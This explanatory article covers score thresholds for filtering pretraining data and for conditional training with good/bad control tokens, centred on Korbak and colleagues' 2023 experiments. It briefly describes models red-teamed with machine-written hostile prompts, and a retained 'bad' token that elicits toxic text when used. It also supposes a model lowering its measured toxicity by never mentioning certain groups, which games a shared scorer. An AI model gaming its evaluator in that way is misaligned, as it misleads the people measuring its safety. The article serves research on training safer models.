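# Quality thresholds for filtering and conditional training of language model data

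## What is a quality threshold on training data?

A quality threshold is a cut-off on a score. Before training a language model, a developer takes the full, unfiltered body of text (the *pool*) and runs a program (the *scorer*) that gives each piece a number for quality or harm. The developer may then discard text on the wrong side of the cut-off (filtering), or keep it with a label that the model learns to use (conditional training).

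### What the model trains on

Pretraining is the stage in which a model sees most of the text it will ever see. The task is to predict the next token, a token being typically a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. For a document x of n tokens, training pushes up this sum:

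log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each token contributes one term to the training loss. Standard pretraining weights all terms equally, so a token from a cookie notice or an insult counts as much as one from a chemistry lesson. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish text worth imitating from other text. The developer has to make that judgement separately, and can make it about whole documents (usually one web page or file each), sentences (or lines, in program code), or individual tokens.

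Much of the pool comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public collection of website snapshots that has been running since 2007. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) report in *The FineWeb Datasets* that this text includes menus, boilerplate and gibberish, which can make a model worse, possibly because hardly anyone uses a model to produce such text. They started with 96 snapshots, and a first round of filters left about 36 trillion tokens. They then removed duplicates and applied some further rules, which left the 15 trillion tokens they released as FineWeb. They also warn that filtering too hard can leave too little text to train on.

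The other reason to score web text is to find harmful content. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed "not safe for work" material from their corpus and scrubbed sensitive personal data. Most developers filter for harm fairly crudely. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the usual practice as simple rules about particular web addresses or explicit profanity, which remove only a small amount of harmful content.

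### From a score to a label

Some scorers return a probability. The FineWeb pipeline kept only pages that a language classifier scored at least 0.65 for being English. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an early, small-scale study that still frames much of this subject, used a toxic-comment classifier that returns the probability that a sentence is toxic.

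Other scorers count features of the text. For personal data, Korbak and colleagues used a detector to count items such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. For Python code, they counted violations of the language's style guide. They divided both counts by the number of characters so that long documents wouldn't score worse just for being long. One FineWeb rule drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation.

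A scorer can also return a grade. Penedo and colleagues had a large language model grade 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. The prompt adds up points. A page earns the first for containing some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, and the fifth for being outstanding for teaching. They then trained a model that needs much less compute to reproduce the grades, and ran it over all 15 trillion tokens. The scorer dates from 2024, but *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) still uses the original grading prompt, adding only information about the language.

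A threshold reduces any quality score to two labels, which loses information. Penedo and colleagues rounded the scores and kept every page graded 3 or more, naming the selection FineWeb-Edu. This rule keeps a page scored 2.6 and discards one scored 2.4, though the two are probably hard to tell apart. It also treats pages scored 3 and 5 identically.

A developer can set the cut-off as a fixed score, as in FineWeb-Edu, or as a rank. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) study the ranked version in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. A classifier learns to tell a small, trusted set of documents from ordinary web text and gives every web document a score between 0 and 1. The developer then keeps the top fraction k, so the choice of how much text to keep determines the cut-off score. If the developer fixes the score instead, the amount of text kept may not be what they expected. *GneissWeb*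 (2025) reports that a threshold of 3 on the FineWeb scorer keeps 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. The *keep rate*, the share of the original tokens that remains after filtering, is therefore 9% at a threshold of 3 and 36% at a threshold of 2.

The amount of data in a Romanian corpus also falls steeply as the quality threshold rises. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports that 31.60 billion tokens pass a threshold of 2.0, 15.23 billion pass 3.0, and only 2.66 billion pass 4.0. From the lowest threshold to the highest, the number of documents falls from 18.7 million to 1.0 million. This is a sharper drop than in tokens because documents with high grades are longer. "We kept the top 5%" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies documents or tokens.

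### High quality and safe are different targets

In this work, "high quality" text means only text that raises benchmark scores when a model is trained on it. Penedo and colleagues used this standard to choose grade 3, which gave the best trade-off between tests of knowledge and reasoning and the other tests they ran. Text is "safe" if it does not teach the model harmful knowledge, such as how to make a chemical weapon, or harmful behaviour, such as insulting people or giving out their addresses.

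A document's educational quality doesn't reliably indicate whether it is harmful. A clear, well-organised guide to culturing a dangerous pathogen might well earn a high educational grade, while a page of scrambled shopping keywords earns a low one but is harmless. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* cites earlier work that found that harmful examples remain in datasets selected for educational value.

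Quality filters and safety filters also differ in how much their errors matter. Very little happens if a quality filter keeps one junk page or drops one good page among millions like it. Missing a page of weapons instructions may matter much more, since a model could learn most of what it knows about the subject from a few such pages. But false alarms from a safety filter also do harm, because they remove harmless text on related subjects. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology. Toxicity scorers can make similar errors with text about groups of people. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), which deals with filters on chat applications rather than training data,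 notes that early versions of Google's Perspective API gave higher toxicity scores to comments containing words like "Muslim" or "gay". A training filter with that fault would reduce the amount of text by and about those groups.

Thresholds also affect very different shares of the data. FineWeb-Edu discards about 91% of its pool. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) graded documents for harm from 0 to 5 and treated the 4.7% that scored 3 or above as harmful.

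### Precision, recall and F1

Because harmful text is rare, plain accuracy is a poor measure of a scorer. Take an invented pool of 1,000 documents, 50 of them truly harmful, and a cut-off that flags 100:

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The scorer classifies 930 of the 1,000 documents correctly. A scorer that never flags anything would classify 950 correctly but be useless. *Precision* is the share of flagged text that is truly bad, here 40 of 100, or 40%. *Recall* is the share of truly bad text that the scorer flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.53.

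If the cut-off instead flags 200 documents and catches 48 of the 50, recall rises to 96%, precision falls to 24%, and F1 falls to 0.38. Someone worried about weapons instructions might still prefer this second setting. F1 weighs missed documents and false alarms equally, and there is often no good reason to do that for safety.

All three measures also depend on who decides which text is actually bad. The FineWeb-Edu scorer, which looks for educational text rather than harmful text, has an F1 of 82% at grade 3. That calculation treats the large model's grades as correct, so it measures how well the scorer reproduces those grades.

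An audit by Minder and colleagues shows how low precision can get in practice. They had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, regrade 975 documents that their scorer had placed in the most severe grade. It confirmed 2.7% as severe and put 61% in the two lowest grades. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code. The 2.7% measures agreement on the top grade, not precision at the cut-off, since a document moved from 5 to 3 would still count as harmful. But 85% of the documents originally graded 3 also got a lower grade the second time, which puts them below the cut-off.

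The audit gives no figure for recall because both samples came from text that the scorer had already flagged. This gap is common, since measuring recall requires reading the unflagged text, which is enormous and nearly all harmless. In the table above, that would mean reading 900 documents to find 10 harmful ones.

### Why a stricter cut-off means more repetition

An *epoch* is one full pass over the training set. The *token budget* is the total number of tokens that the model processes in training, repeats included. If the pool holds D tokens and the filter has a keep rate of k, then k × D tokens remain, and each epoch uses up that many tokens of the budget. Hence:

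epochs = token budget / tokens kept = token budget / (k × D)

Korbak and colleagues had a training budget of 3.32 billion tokens and a pool of the same size, so training without a filter takes one epoch. A cut-off that keeps half the text leaves 1.66 billion tokens and requires two epochs, and one that keeps a quarter requires four. Whenever the pool and budget are equal, the number of epochs is 1/k, where k is the fraction of text kept. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes such a case for Arabic, where text was scarce. The researchers copied the filtered data ten times at a keep rate of 10% and five times at 20%.

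When the pool is large, a strict cut-off can leave enough data for a short training run without repetition, but too little for a long one. Penedo and colleagues tested FineWeb-Edu by training models on 350 billion tokens, about a quarter of the 1.3 trillion that passed their strict cut-off, so no data was repeated. A run of 15 trillion tokens would need more than eleven epochs of the same data, or fewer than three if the cut-off were lowered to grade 2. A cut-off that does no harm in a small test can therefore hurt the full run, depending on how much repetition the model tolerates, which other experiments have studied.

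A safety cut-off usually requires less repetition of the remaining data. Minder and colleagues treated documents containing 5.5% of their tokens as harmful. If those documents were deleted from a one-epoch run, training on the same number of tokens would take only about 1.06 epochs.

A stricter threshold changes both which text a model trains on and how often that text repeats, so comparing two thresholds at a fixed budget mixes the two effects. Nait Saada and colleagues avoided this by using only values of k that left enough text to train without repeats, which was possible with a pool of 32 trillion tokens. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered set from a larger initial pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered sets had the same number of examples. Both designs isolate the effect of content, but they require spare text, which a developer who has already used up the pool doesn't have.

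### The choices a developer faces

The most obvious decision is where to set the threshold, which depends on the size of the data pool and the length of the training run, as calculated above.

A less visible choice is which unit of text to score. The FineWeb-Edu scorer accepts at most 512 tokens, so *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) splits longer texts into chunks and averages their scores. An average can hide one very bad passage in a long, otherwise unremarkable document. Korbak and colleagues scored single sentences for toxicity, partly because their classifier had learned from short comments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) scores individual tokens and explores cut-offs with extremely high recall and low precision.

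Developers can delete text that fails the threshold, or keep it and mark it. If they delete it, every false alarm removes a document that should have been kept. If they mark it with a control token, a special vocabulary item that represents the label, a false alarm only gives the document a wrong label. Minder and colleagues could tolerate their scorer's poor precision because their main method deletes nothing. It inserts a short comment in the voice of a well-behaved assistant, so a false alarm only adds a needless comment to harmless text. Korbak and colleagues argue that undesirable text should stay in the training data, since removing it reduces the model's capabilities and can make the model less robust. Chen and colleagues object that a model trained on labelled harmful text still learns its content, which a user may find a way to extract.

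## How do document filtering and sentence-level conditional training work?

Korbak and colleagues define filtering and conditional training as two objectives that use the same scores, one for each sentence or line of code. They filter documents by average score, but for conditional training they label each sentence separately. Conditional training gave the best overall trade-off in their comparison.

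### Filtering by average score

Take a document x made of m sentences, s₁ to sₘ. A reward function R gives each sentence a number that is higher for better text. Korbak and colleagues define reward as the negative of a harm score, so a sentence with a 2% probability of being toxic has a reward of −0.02, and no sentence can do better than 0. The objective for filtering is:

L(x) = log p(x), if avg R(x) > t

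L(x) = 0, otherwise

avg R(x) = [R(s₁) + R(s₂) + … + R(sₘ)] / m

Training maximizes L(x) for this document. Here log p(x) is the standard pretraining objective, and t is the threshold. When L(x) is zero regardless of what the model predicts, the document does not affect the model's weights.

Running a document through the model only to ignore it would waste compute. Korbak and colleagues therefore removed the failing documents beforehand and made several passes over the rest to fill the token budget. Replying to readers of their online summary of the paper, Korbak and colleagues said that the filter kept the best-scoring 25%, which meant about four epochs. (The list of models in Korbak and colleagues' released code calls the filtered models "Filtering median", which would fit a keep rate of 50% better, so the 25% is not beyond doubt.)

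The average gives every sentence equal weight regardless of length. A three-word insult therefore counts as much as a sixty-word sentence about the weather.

### Labelling every sentence

Conditional training uses two control tokens, "good" and "bad", and puts one of them before each sentence. The objective is:

L(x) = log p(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …, cₘ, sₘ)

cᵢ = "good" if R(sᵢ) ≥ t, and "bad" otherwise

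cᵢ is the control token for sentence i, and t is again a threshold, but it may differ from the earlier one. Suppose a football report reads "The match started late. The referee is an idiot. It ended 2–1." The model trains on the whole report, with a good token inserted before the first and third sentences and a bad token before the second.

The control tokens are part of the text, so the model has to predict them too. Splitting up the objective makes this visible:

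L(x) = sum over i of [ log p(cᵢ | everything before it) + log p(sᵢ | everything before it, cᵢ) ]

The first term trains the model to predict from the preceding text whether the next sentence will be good or bad. The second trains it to write a sentence that fits the label. Because the model learns to predict labels, it will also produce them when it generates text.

Filtering and conditional training both use the ordinary next-token loss and change only the dataset settings, according to the documentation for Korbak and colleagues' code. A developer can therefore apply either method to an existing training pipeline by rewriting the data. Conditional training uses some of the token budget for control tokens, which serve as labels. They make up roughly one token in twenty if sentences average 20 tokens, and a larger share in code with short lines.

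Earlier work had usually put one control token before a whole document. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each sentence worked substantially better. The football report has two good sentences and one bad one, so any single label for the whole document would be wrong for at least one sentence.

It may seem odd to train on bad sentences in order to generate good ones. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes the method as imitating internet text conditioned on its alignment score, the score for how well the text fits human preferences. Since the scorer and the threshold fix each label, the ideal result is easy to write down. Given some preceding text, a perfect model would use these probabilities after a good token:

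p(s | good) = p(s) / P(good), if s passes the threshold

p(s | good) = 0, if s fails

P(good) is the total probability of all sentences that pass. A perfect model trained only on the passing sentences, in the same contexts, would have the same probabilities. Keeping the bad sentences can therefore help only because real models are imperfect and their data is finite. A model still learns grammar, facts and how one sentence follows another from the bad sentences, and it uses the same weights for both labels. Korbak and colleagues argue similarly in their summary that control tokens separate what a model learns from what it generates.

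### Which side of the cut-off is "good"?

The published thresholds don't fit the published formulas as they stand. Rewards are never above zero, but the thresholds that Korbak and colleagues list are all zero or positive:

| Task | Harm score | Filtering cut-off (document average) | Conditional cut-off (sentence or line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Probability that a sentence is toxic | 0.00078 | 0.00056 |
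| Personal data | Items found per character | 0.000286 | 0 |
| Python style | Violations per character | 0.00236 | 0 |

Taken literally, the rule "good if R ≥ 0.00056" would mark every sentence in the toxicity data as bad, and the filter would discard the entire pool. The thresholds make sense only as upper limits on harm. The documentation of Korbak and colleagues' code supports this reading, since it uses a "misalignment score" that is the probability of toxicity, so higher scores are worse. *Dataset Card for pile-pii-scrubadub*, the page that accompanies the scored data, also supports it. Despite its title, it describes a dataset with a toxicity score for every sentence and the average for every document.

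None of these descriptions spells out the comparison itself, but only one direction works. Writing h for the harm score, so that R = −h, the toxicity rules become:

- keep the document if the average of h is below 0.00078;
- mark the sentence good if h is at most 0.00056, and bad otherwise.

Where the table gives a cut-off of zero, the rule for labels has to use "at least" rather than "more than", because zero is the highest reward a sentence can get and a strict inequality would leave no good sentences. With this cut-off, a sentence is good only if the detector finds no personal data in it, and a line of code is good only if it has no style violations. The personal-data detector looks for names of people, places and organisations, so even a harmless sentence about Paris would probably get the bad label.

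### Two documents under both rules

The toxicity cut-offs can treat the same text differently, as two invented ten-sentence documents show. Document A has nine very mild sentences with a harm score of 0.0002 each and one plainly toxic sentence that scores 0.9. In Document B, every sentence scores 0.0007.

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence scores | nine at 0.0002, one at 0.9 | ten at 0.0007 |
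| Average | (9 × 0.0002 + 0.9) / 10 ≈ 0.09 | 0.0007 |
| Filtering, cut-off 0.00078 | discards all ten sentences | keeps all ten sentences |
| Conditional training, cut-off 0.00056 | marks nine good and one bad | marks all ten bad |

The average for document A is more than a hundred times the cut-off, so the filter throws out nine harmless sentences along with the toxic one. Conditional training keeps the nine as examples of good text and uses the toxic one as an example of bad text. If the toxic sentence comes in the middle, the model also trains on a good sentence that follows an insult, which filtered data would rarely contain.

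With the other nine sentences at 0.0002, the filter would discard document A once the tenth reached 0.006, a toxicity probability of 0.6%, which is far below 0.9. Toxicity scores are so uneven that the average mostly reflects the worst sentence. A document with one sentence at 0.9 and the rest at 0.0002 would pass the filter only if it had more than about 1,550 sentences. The documents in this pool averaged about 1,700 tokens, which is probably under a hundred sentences.

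Document B is harmless by any ordinary standard, since each sentence has a toxicity probability of 0.07%. It gets ten bad labels because the conditional cut-off is stricter. Korbak and colleagues told a reader that they marked only about the safest 5% of sentences as good and the rest as bad, so "bad" text was often not bad. Document B is more typical than document A, whose nine mild sentences would all fall in the safest 5%.

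If all documents were equally long and the filter kept every document containing a good sentence, the 5% of sentences that are good would make up only a fifth of the sentences in the 25% of documents kept. A model trained on filtered data therefore learns to imitate a lot of text that conditional training labels bad. The two methods in this study differ in strictness as well as in whether they delete text or label it.

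A stricter cut-off also affects the two methods differently. Lowering the filter's cut-off to keep only the safest 5% of the text would require about twenty epochs over what remains. Lowering the cut-off for labels causes no repetition, but leaves the model fewer examples of "good" sentences to learn from. If 5% of the sentences in a 3.32-billion-token pool are labelled good, and they are of average length, they contain about 166 million tokens.

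### Generating text with control tokens

After training, the user has to prompt the model for good text. Korbak and colleagues started each sample with the marker that separates documents, followed by the good token. Without further precautions, the model would write one sentence and then another control token, as in its training data, and that token might be the bad one.

To prevent this, they blocked the control tokens for the toxicity and personal-data models. Blocking sets the probabilities of the good and bad tokens to zero at every step and scales up the rest so they add up to one. Suppose that at the end of a sentence the model gives 60% to the good token, 35% to the bad token and 5% to all ordinary words together. Blocking leaves only the ordinary words and makes each twenty times as probable as before.

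The published settings for the released toxicity model, *hungry_saha* on Hugging Face (a site where researchers share models and data), use the same arrangement. Its two tokens are named "aligned" and "misaligned", and the sampling settings prevent the model from generating either one.

For code, Korbak and colleagues blocked only the bad token. The model could write a good token before each new line, which kept the label close to the text it applied to, and a clean-up step deleted these tokens before anyone used the code. In a separate test of whether programs work, they put one good token at the start and blocked both tokens after that.

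Blocking both tokens means that only the first sentence of the output directly follows a label, whereas nearly every sentence in training did. For later sentences, the model must rely on the opening token and the text it has already written. This probably matters little in these experiments, where samples had at most 128 tokens, but it might matter more for long answers.

When a user supplies a prompt, the good token can go before the prompt or between the prompt and the reply. Korbak and colleagues put it before the prompt when they attacked their models with hostile prompts. This effectively labels the prompt good, even if it is an insult. The settings for *hungry_saha* include a test that puts difficult prompts before the control token, so that the label applies to the reply. The second order looks closer to the training data, where a good sentence could follow a bad one.

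The bad token also remains in the model. In reply to a question, Korbak and colleagues said that the models tend to write toxic text when the bad token replaces the good one. One reader suggested deleting the bad token from the vocabulary and the weights before release, so that anyone who wanted the bad mode would have to rediscover the numbers that represent the token.

### Why 1% of sentences have no label

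Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences unmarked, which slightly improved their main measure of capability with a negligible increase in undesirable output. The measure was the distance between the model's probabilities and those of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model from 2020. They sampled texts from GPT-3 and averaged log [p_GPT3(x) / p(x)] over them, where p is the probability under the model they were testing. The average is large if that model assigns low probability to GPT-3's text.

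GPT-3 doesn't generate control tokens. Korbak and colleagues added a "good" token to the start of each GPT-3 sample, but the samples still had no tokens between sentences. They conjecture that this made the samples out of distribution for a model trained with a token before every sentence, and that leaving some training sentences unmarked reduced the problem.

A rough calculation makes the conjecture plausible. If 1% of sentences have no label, a well-trained model should assign about a 1% probability to the next sentence starting without one. Each missing label then adds about log 100, or 4.6, to the distance. A model that was never trained on unlabeled sentences could put that probability at one in a million, which would add 13.8. If the conjecture is right, part of the improvement comes from a better fit to the test rather than from greater capability. The unlabeled sentences probably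 also help when both control tokens are blocked, since they are the model's only training examples of sentences that start without one.

Labels can cover much less than 99% of the text. Korbak and colleagues cite PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model whose developers used control tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data and still got good results for toxicity.

### Adding labels to an existing model

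A developer may want to use labels when finetuning a model, which means training it further after standard pretraining. The model's vocabulary has no good or bad token, so the developer must add two *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model.

Korbak and colleagues set each new token's embedding to the mean of all the existing ones, plus a small amount of random noise (0.01) so that the good and bad tokens don't start out identical. If the embeddings were completely random, the new tokens might start out with high probabilities and disturb the model's predictions everywhere.

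The mean is a safe starting point because it keeps the new token's initial probability low. Their models used the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which scores each possible next token by multiplying its embedding by a list of numbers summarising the text so far. A token whose embedding is the mean of the others therefore gets the mean of their scores. The model converts scores to probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. The exponential of a mean is never larger than the mean of the exponentials, so, leaving the noise aside, the new token starts with at most an average share of the probability, or about 1 in 50,000 for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

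This protects the old predictions, but the model still has to learn what the new tokens mean. Korbak and colleagues saw a notable drop in both capability and alignment over the first 100 million tokens of finetuning, which was a third of their shorter run of about 300 million tokens. Models that use control tokens from the start of pretraining avoid this problem.

### Where the idea came from

Conditional training was used for other purposes before it was applied to safety. Korbak and colleagues trace it to Ficler and Goldberg's 2017 work on controlling the style of generated text, Fan and colleagues' 2018 work on story generation, and CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues published in 2019. In such a model, a control code marks a property of the text that follows, and the user picks the code for the kind of text they want. In Korbak and colleagues' work, the code marks whether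 a sentence passes a threshold on a harm score.

The other source is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a high reward. In the *offline* version, the system can't try actions out and must learn from a record of past behaviour, with a reward for each piece. Some of that behaviour is poor, so copying the whole record would mean copying the mistakes. In 2019, Schmidhuber proposed "upside-down" reinforcement learning, which treats the reward as an input instead of something to predict. Chen and colleagues introduced the decision transformer in 2021, which trains on sequences of rewards, situations and actions. To use it, one supplies a high reward and the model generates an action to match.

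In this analogy, the text so far is the situation, the next sentence is the action and the control token is the reward. According to Korbak's thesis, his co-author Ethan Perez had the initial idea for the study and Korbak turned it into concrete experiments. The main simplification was to reduce the reward to two values, so a user can't ask for anything better than "above the cut-off". In their online summary, Korbak and colleagues note that labels could instead record several levels of quality for several preferences at once.

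## Which did better when both were tried on the same data?

Conditional training beat filtering on most measures when Korbak and colleagues compared them on the same text in 2023. Filtering won on one of the three harm scores and on a test of whether the models' code worked. The models were small even by 2023 standards, and the two methods differed in several ways at once, which weakens the evidence that labelling text works better than deleting it.

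### The experiment

Korbak and colleagues trained every model from scratch, using the design of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each run processed 3.32 billion tokens, the best use of compute for a model that size according to the scaling laws of the time. For toxicity and personal data, they drew training data from a sample of 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text. For code style, they drew it from 1.5 million Python files from GitHub.

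Besides standard pretraining, filtering and conditional training, the experiments included unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of bad sentences, and two kinds of weighted regression, which give sentences with higher rewards more weight in the loss.

Each model's harm score was the average over 4,096 texts of up to 128 tokens, sampled without a prompt. Capability was measured by the distance from GPT-3 (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), where lower is better. For code, the distance was from a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's programming model.

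This capability measure detects gross failures, such as a model that keeps repeating itself. But Korbak and colleagues warn that it favours models trained the way GPT-3 was, on ordinary text with no constraints. A model that has learned to avoid some kinds of text scores worse because its output differs more from GPT-3's, even if it is just as capable. So they also ran conventional benchmarks.

### Picking the thresholds

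For filtering, Korbak and colleagues set the threshold at a percentile of the documents' average rewards, so each threshold set the share of documents kept. They tried several thresholds for each method and tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each one. They then chose the threshold with the best combination of harm score and distance from GPT-3, but they give no formula for weighing the two.

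This sweep produced the cut-offs already listed for each task. Within each task, standard pretraining, filtering and conditional training ended up with the same learning rate and batch size, so those settings can't explain the differences in their results.

The results of the threshold sweep appear only as a plot, which is less informative than the thresholds chosen from it. Conditional training worked well with only about 5% of sentences labelled good, while the chosen filter kept 25% of the data. Filtering at the cut-off used for conditional training would have left very little text. The chosen thresholds don't show how quickly capability falls as a filter tightens.

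The sweep also makes the main results look slightly better than they should. The thresholds were the best of several on the same two measures used in the main comparison, and standard pretraining had no threshold to tune. This hardly matters for a thirteenfold difference in toxicity, but it could matter for small gaps between methods.

### Harm scores and capability

The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. If every sample had scored either 0 or 1, that would mean about 58 toxic samples out of 4,096 in the first case and four or five in the second.

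Conditional training had the lowest harm score on toxicity and personal data, with filtering second. Filtering had the lowest score on Python style. Both methods' scores kept falling during training with no clear sign of levelling off, which Korbak and colleagues took to suggest that more data would lower them further.

The two methods differed more in how they affected the model's capabilities. On personal data and Python style, filtering moved the model further from GPT-3 or Codex than any other method. Conditional training was the only method that no other method beat on both harm and capability in any of the three tasks. It also did slightly better than standard pretraining on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Most of the other methods lowered accuracy on that test, especially in the toxicity task.

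On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the differences were small. Korbak and colleagues finetuned each model on eight tasks and averaged the scores:

| Pretraining method | Average GLUE score, toxicity models | Average GLUE score, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |

The standard deviations, between 0.5 and 0.9 points, come from repeating the finetuning three times, so they don't include variation between pretraining runs. For the toxicity models, the gap between conditional training and filtering comes almost entirely from CoLA, a task in which a model judges whether sentences are grammatical. The conditional model scored 33.4 on it and the filtered model 29.9. Both averaged 76.9 on the other seven tasks. The personal-data models give clearer evidence against filtering, since the conditional model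 scored higher than the filtered model on all eight tasks. Among these models, though, unlikelihood training averaged 72.9, above standard pretraining, so differences of under a point probably don't mean much.

Filtering did better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. Korbak and colleagues let each model write up to 100 programs per problem and counted a problem as solved if any of them passed. Of the methods that used harm scores, only filtering matched standard pretraining on this measure. Conditional training did no better than weighted regression.

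Filtering did best on HumanEval but also had the largest capability penalty on code, probably because the two tests measure different things. The penalty measures distance from Codex, whose output presumably resembles ordinary GitHub code, including its style violations. A model that writes tidier code can therefore move away from Codex without getting worse at programming. The HumanEval set-up may also have put the conditional model at a disadvantage, because it used a single good token at the start, while nearly every line in the model's training data had a label.

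### Hostile prompts and late labels

Korbak and colleagues also had another OpenAI model, InstructGPT, write prompts to provoke bad output, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. Conditional training and filtering resisted these prompts best overall, although unlikelihood training was far more robust than either on toxicity. No method was safe, since harm scores were still rising after the tenth round.

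The paper then tested whether labels could be introduced later in pretraining. Models had standard pretraining on half or nine-tenths of the data, and conditional training only on the remainder. For personal data, the harm score was 0.0013 with labels from the start, 0.0018 with labels for the second half, and 0.0023 with labels for roughly the last tenth. (The paper gives the last figure for "3.3B tokens", evidently a slip for 330 million.) The gap was wider under attack. The model with labels from the start took ten rounds of attack to reach the harm score that a late-labelled model had after one.

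In their online summary, Korbak and colleagues explain this with the Fresh Start Hypothesis, that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, but they admit that they lack strong evidence for it. The models with late labels also saw fewer labels, and the shortest run used about a third of its tokens to recover from adding the new control tokens. Labelling throughout training therefore did better than labelling at the end, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of starting early from that of having more labels.

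Later work on other methods also favours an early start. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compares a model that had harm tags from pretraining with one that got them only in finetuning. After both had some further training on harmless data, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time on the first and about 30% on the second. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* finds that filtering is much less effective when it starts later. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* finds benefits from introducing safety data at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

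### Several differences at once

It would be natural to conclude from the main results that labelling bad text is better than deleting it. But deletion was only one of the differences between the two methods. For toxicity, they compare as follows:

| | Filtering | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| What the threshold applies to | A document's average score | A single sentence |
| What happens to text that fails | Deleted | Kept with a bad label |
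| Share that passes | About 25% of the data | About 5% of sentences |
| Different tokens seen | About 0.83 billion | 3.32 billion |
| Epochs | About four | One |
| Control tokens when generating | None | Good token first, then both blocked |

Repetition is the most obvious alternative explanation for the filtered model's lower capability. A model trained four times on 0.83 billion tokens may learn less than one trained once on four times as much text, whatever the filter removed. Training a model for four epochs on a random, unfiltered quarter of the documents would help test this. If that model lost as much capability as the filtered one, the choice of documents would explain little of the loss. Another test would be to filter a pool four times as large and train for one epoch, much as Chen and colleagues did. The Pile had enough text for this, but Korbak and colleagues report neither test.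 Their design does match the situation of a developer with no spare text.

Repetition may not be the whole explanation. The toxicity and personal-data pools were the same size, so if the filter kept a quarter of each, the amount of repetition was also the same. Yet filtering greatly increased the distance from GPT-3 only on personal data. The personal-data filter probably removed a lot of news and biography, which are full of names. The pattern was reversed on LAMBADA, where filtering reduced accuracy more on toxicity.

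Korbak and colleagues report, without giving figures, that conditional training did better with sentence labels than with document labels. Some of its advantage over filtering may therefore come from judging smaller pieces of text. To find out how much, one would need to test conditional training with whole-document labels and filtering that deletes single sentences, using the same scores.

In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared filtering with conditioning in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They scored 5,000 recordings of people operating a simulated robot arm by progress towards the goal. For each method, they applied the scores either to whole recordings or to windows of ten frames, less than a second each. Filtering kept the best half of the data and repeated it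 so that both methods had the same number of training updates. Conditioning kept all the data and added a quality label from 1 to 5 to the instruction. They ran every combination with three models and two ways of measuring progress, then finetuned each version and tested it on 24 tasks.

Conditioning on labels worked better on whole recordings in five of six comparisons, while filtering worked better on short windows in four, with one tie. The 2023 experiment used the opposite pairing, with labels on small units and filtering on large ones. The better method also depended on the model. Filtering beat conditioning in all four comparisons for X-VLA, while SmolVLA did better with conditioning. These rankings may not carry over to language models, because the data were robot movements rather than text and the test measured task success rather than harm. But they make it risky to conclude from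 one pairing that labels generally beat filtering.

Yan and colleagues also compared filtering with a random selection of the same size, a control that the 2023 experiment lacked. Filtering by one measure of progress beat random selection by 1.08 to 5.75 percentage points in the two models they tested. With the other measure, filtering short windows did 3 points worse than random selection for X-VLA. A filter's choice of data can therefore make a model perform worse, even when the amount of data and training is the same.

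### One scorer for labels and test

Korbak and colleagues measured harm with the same scorers that had judged the training data, so a scorer's errors affect both training and evaluation. If the toxicity classifier misses a politely worded insult, the sentence can get a good label in training, and the model can produce similar sentences in the test without any effect on its score. If the classifier instead assigns too much toxicity to mentions of a religious or ethnic group, a model scores better by never mentioning the group. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge in their summary that such classifiers can be exploited in ways like these.

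This mostly weakens the comparison with standard pretraining, which made no use of the scorer. The thirteenfold drop is in toxicity as measured by the classifier, and human readers might find a smaller one. The comparison between filtering and conditional training is fairer because both used the same scorer. It may still favour conditional training somewhat, since that method labelled each sentence by its score and used a stricter cut-off. The problem is smaller for Python style, where the checker applies rules from a published guide and has little room for blind spots. Filtering had the better harm score only on that task, but a single task can't show that the scorer explains the difference.

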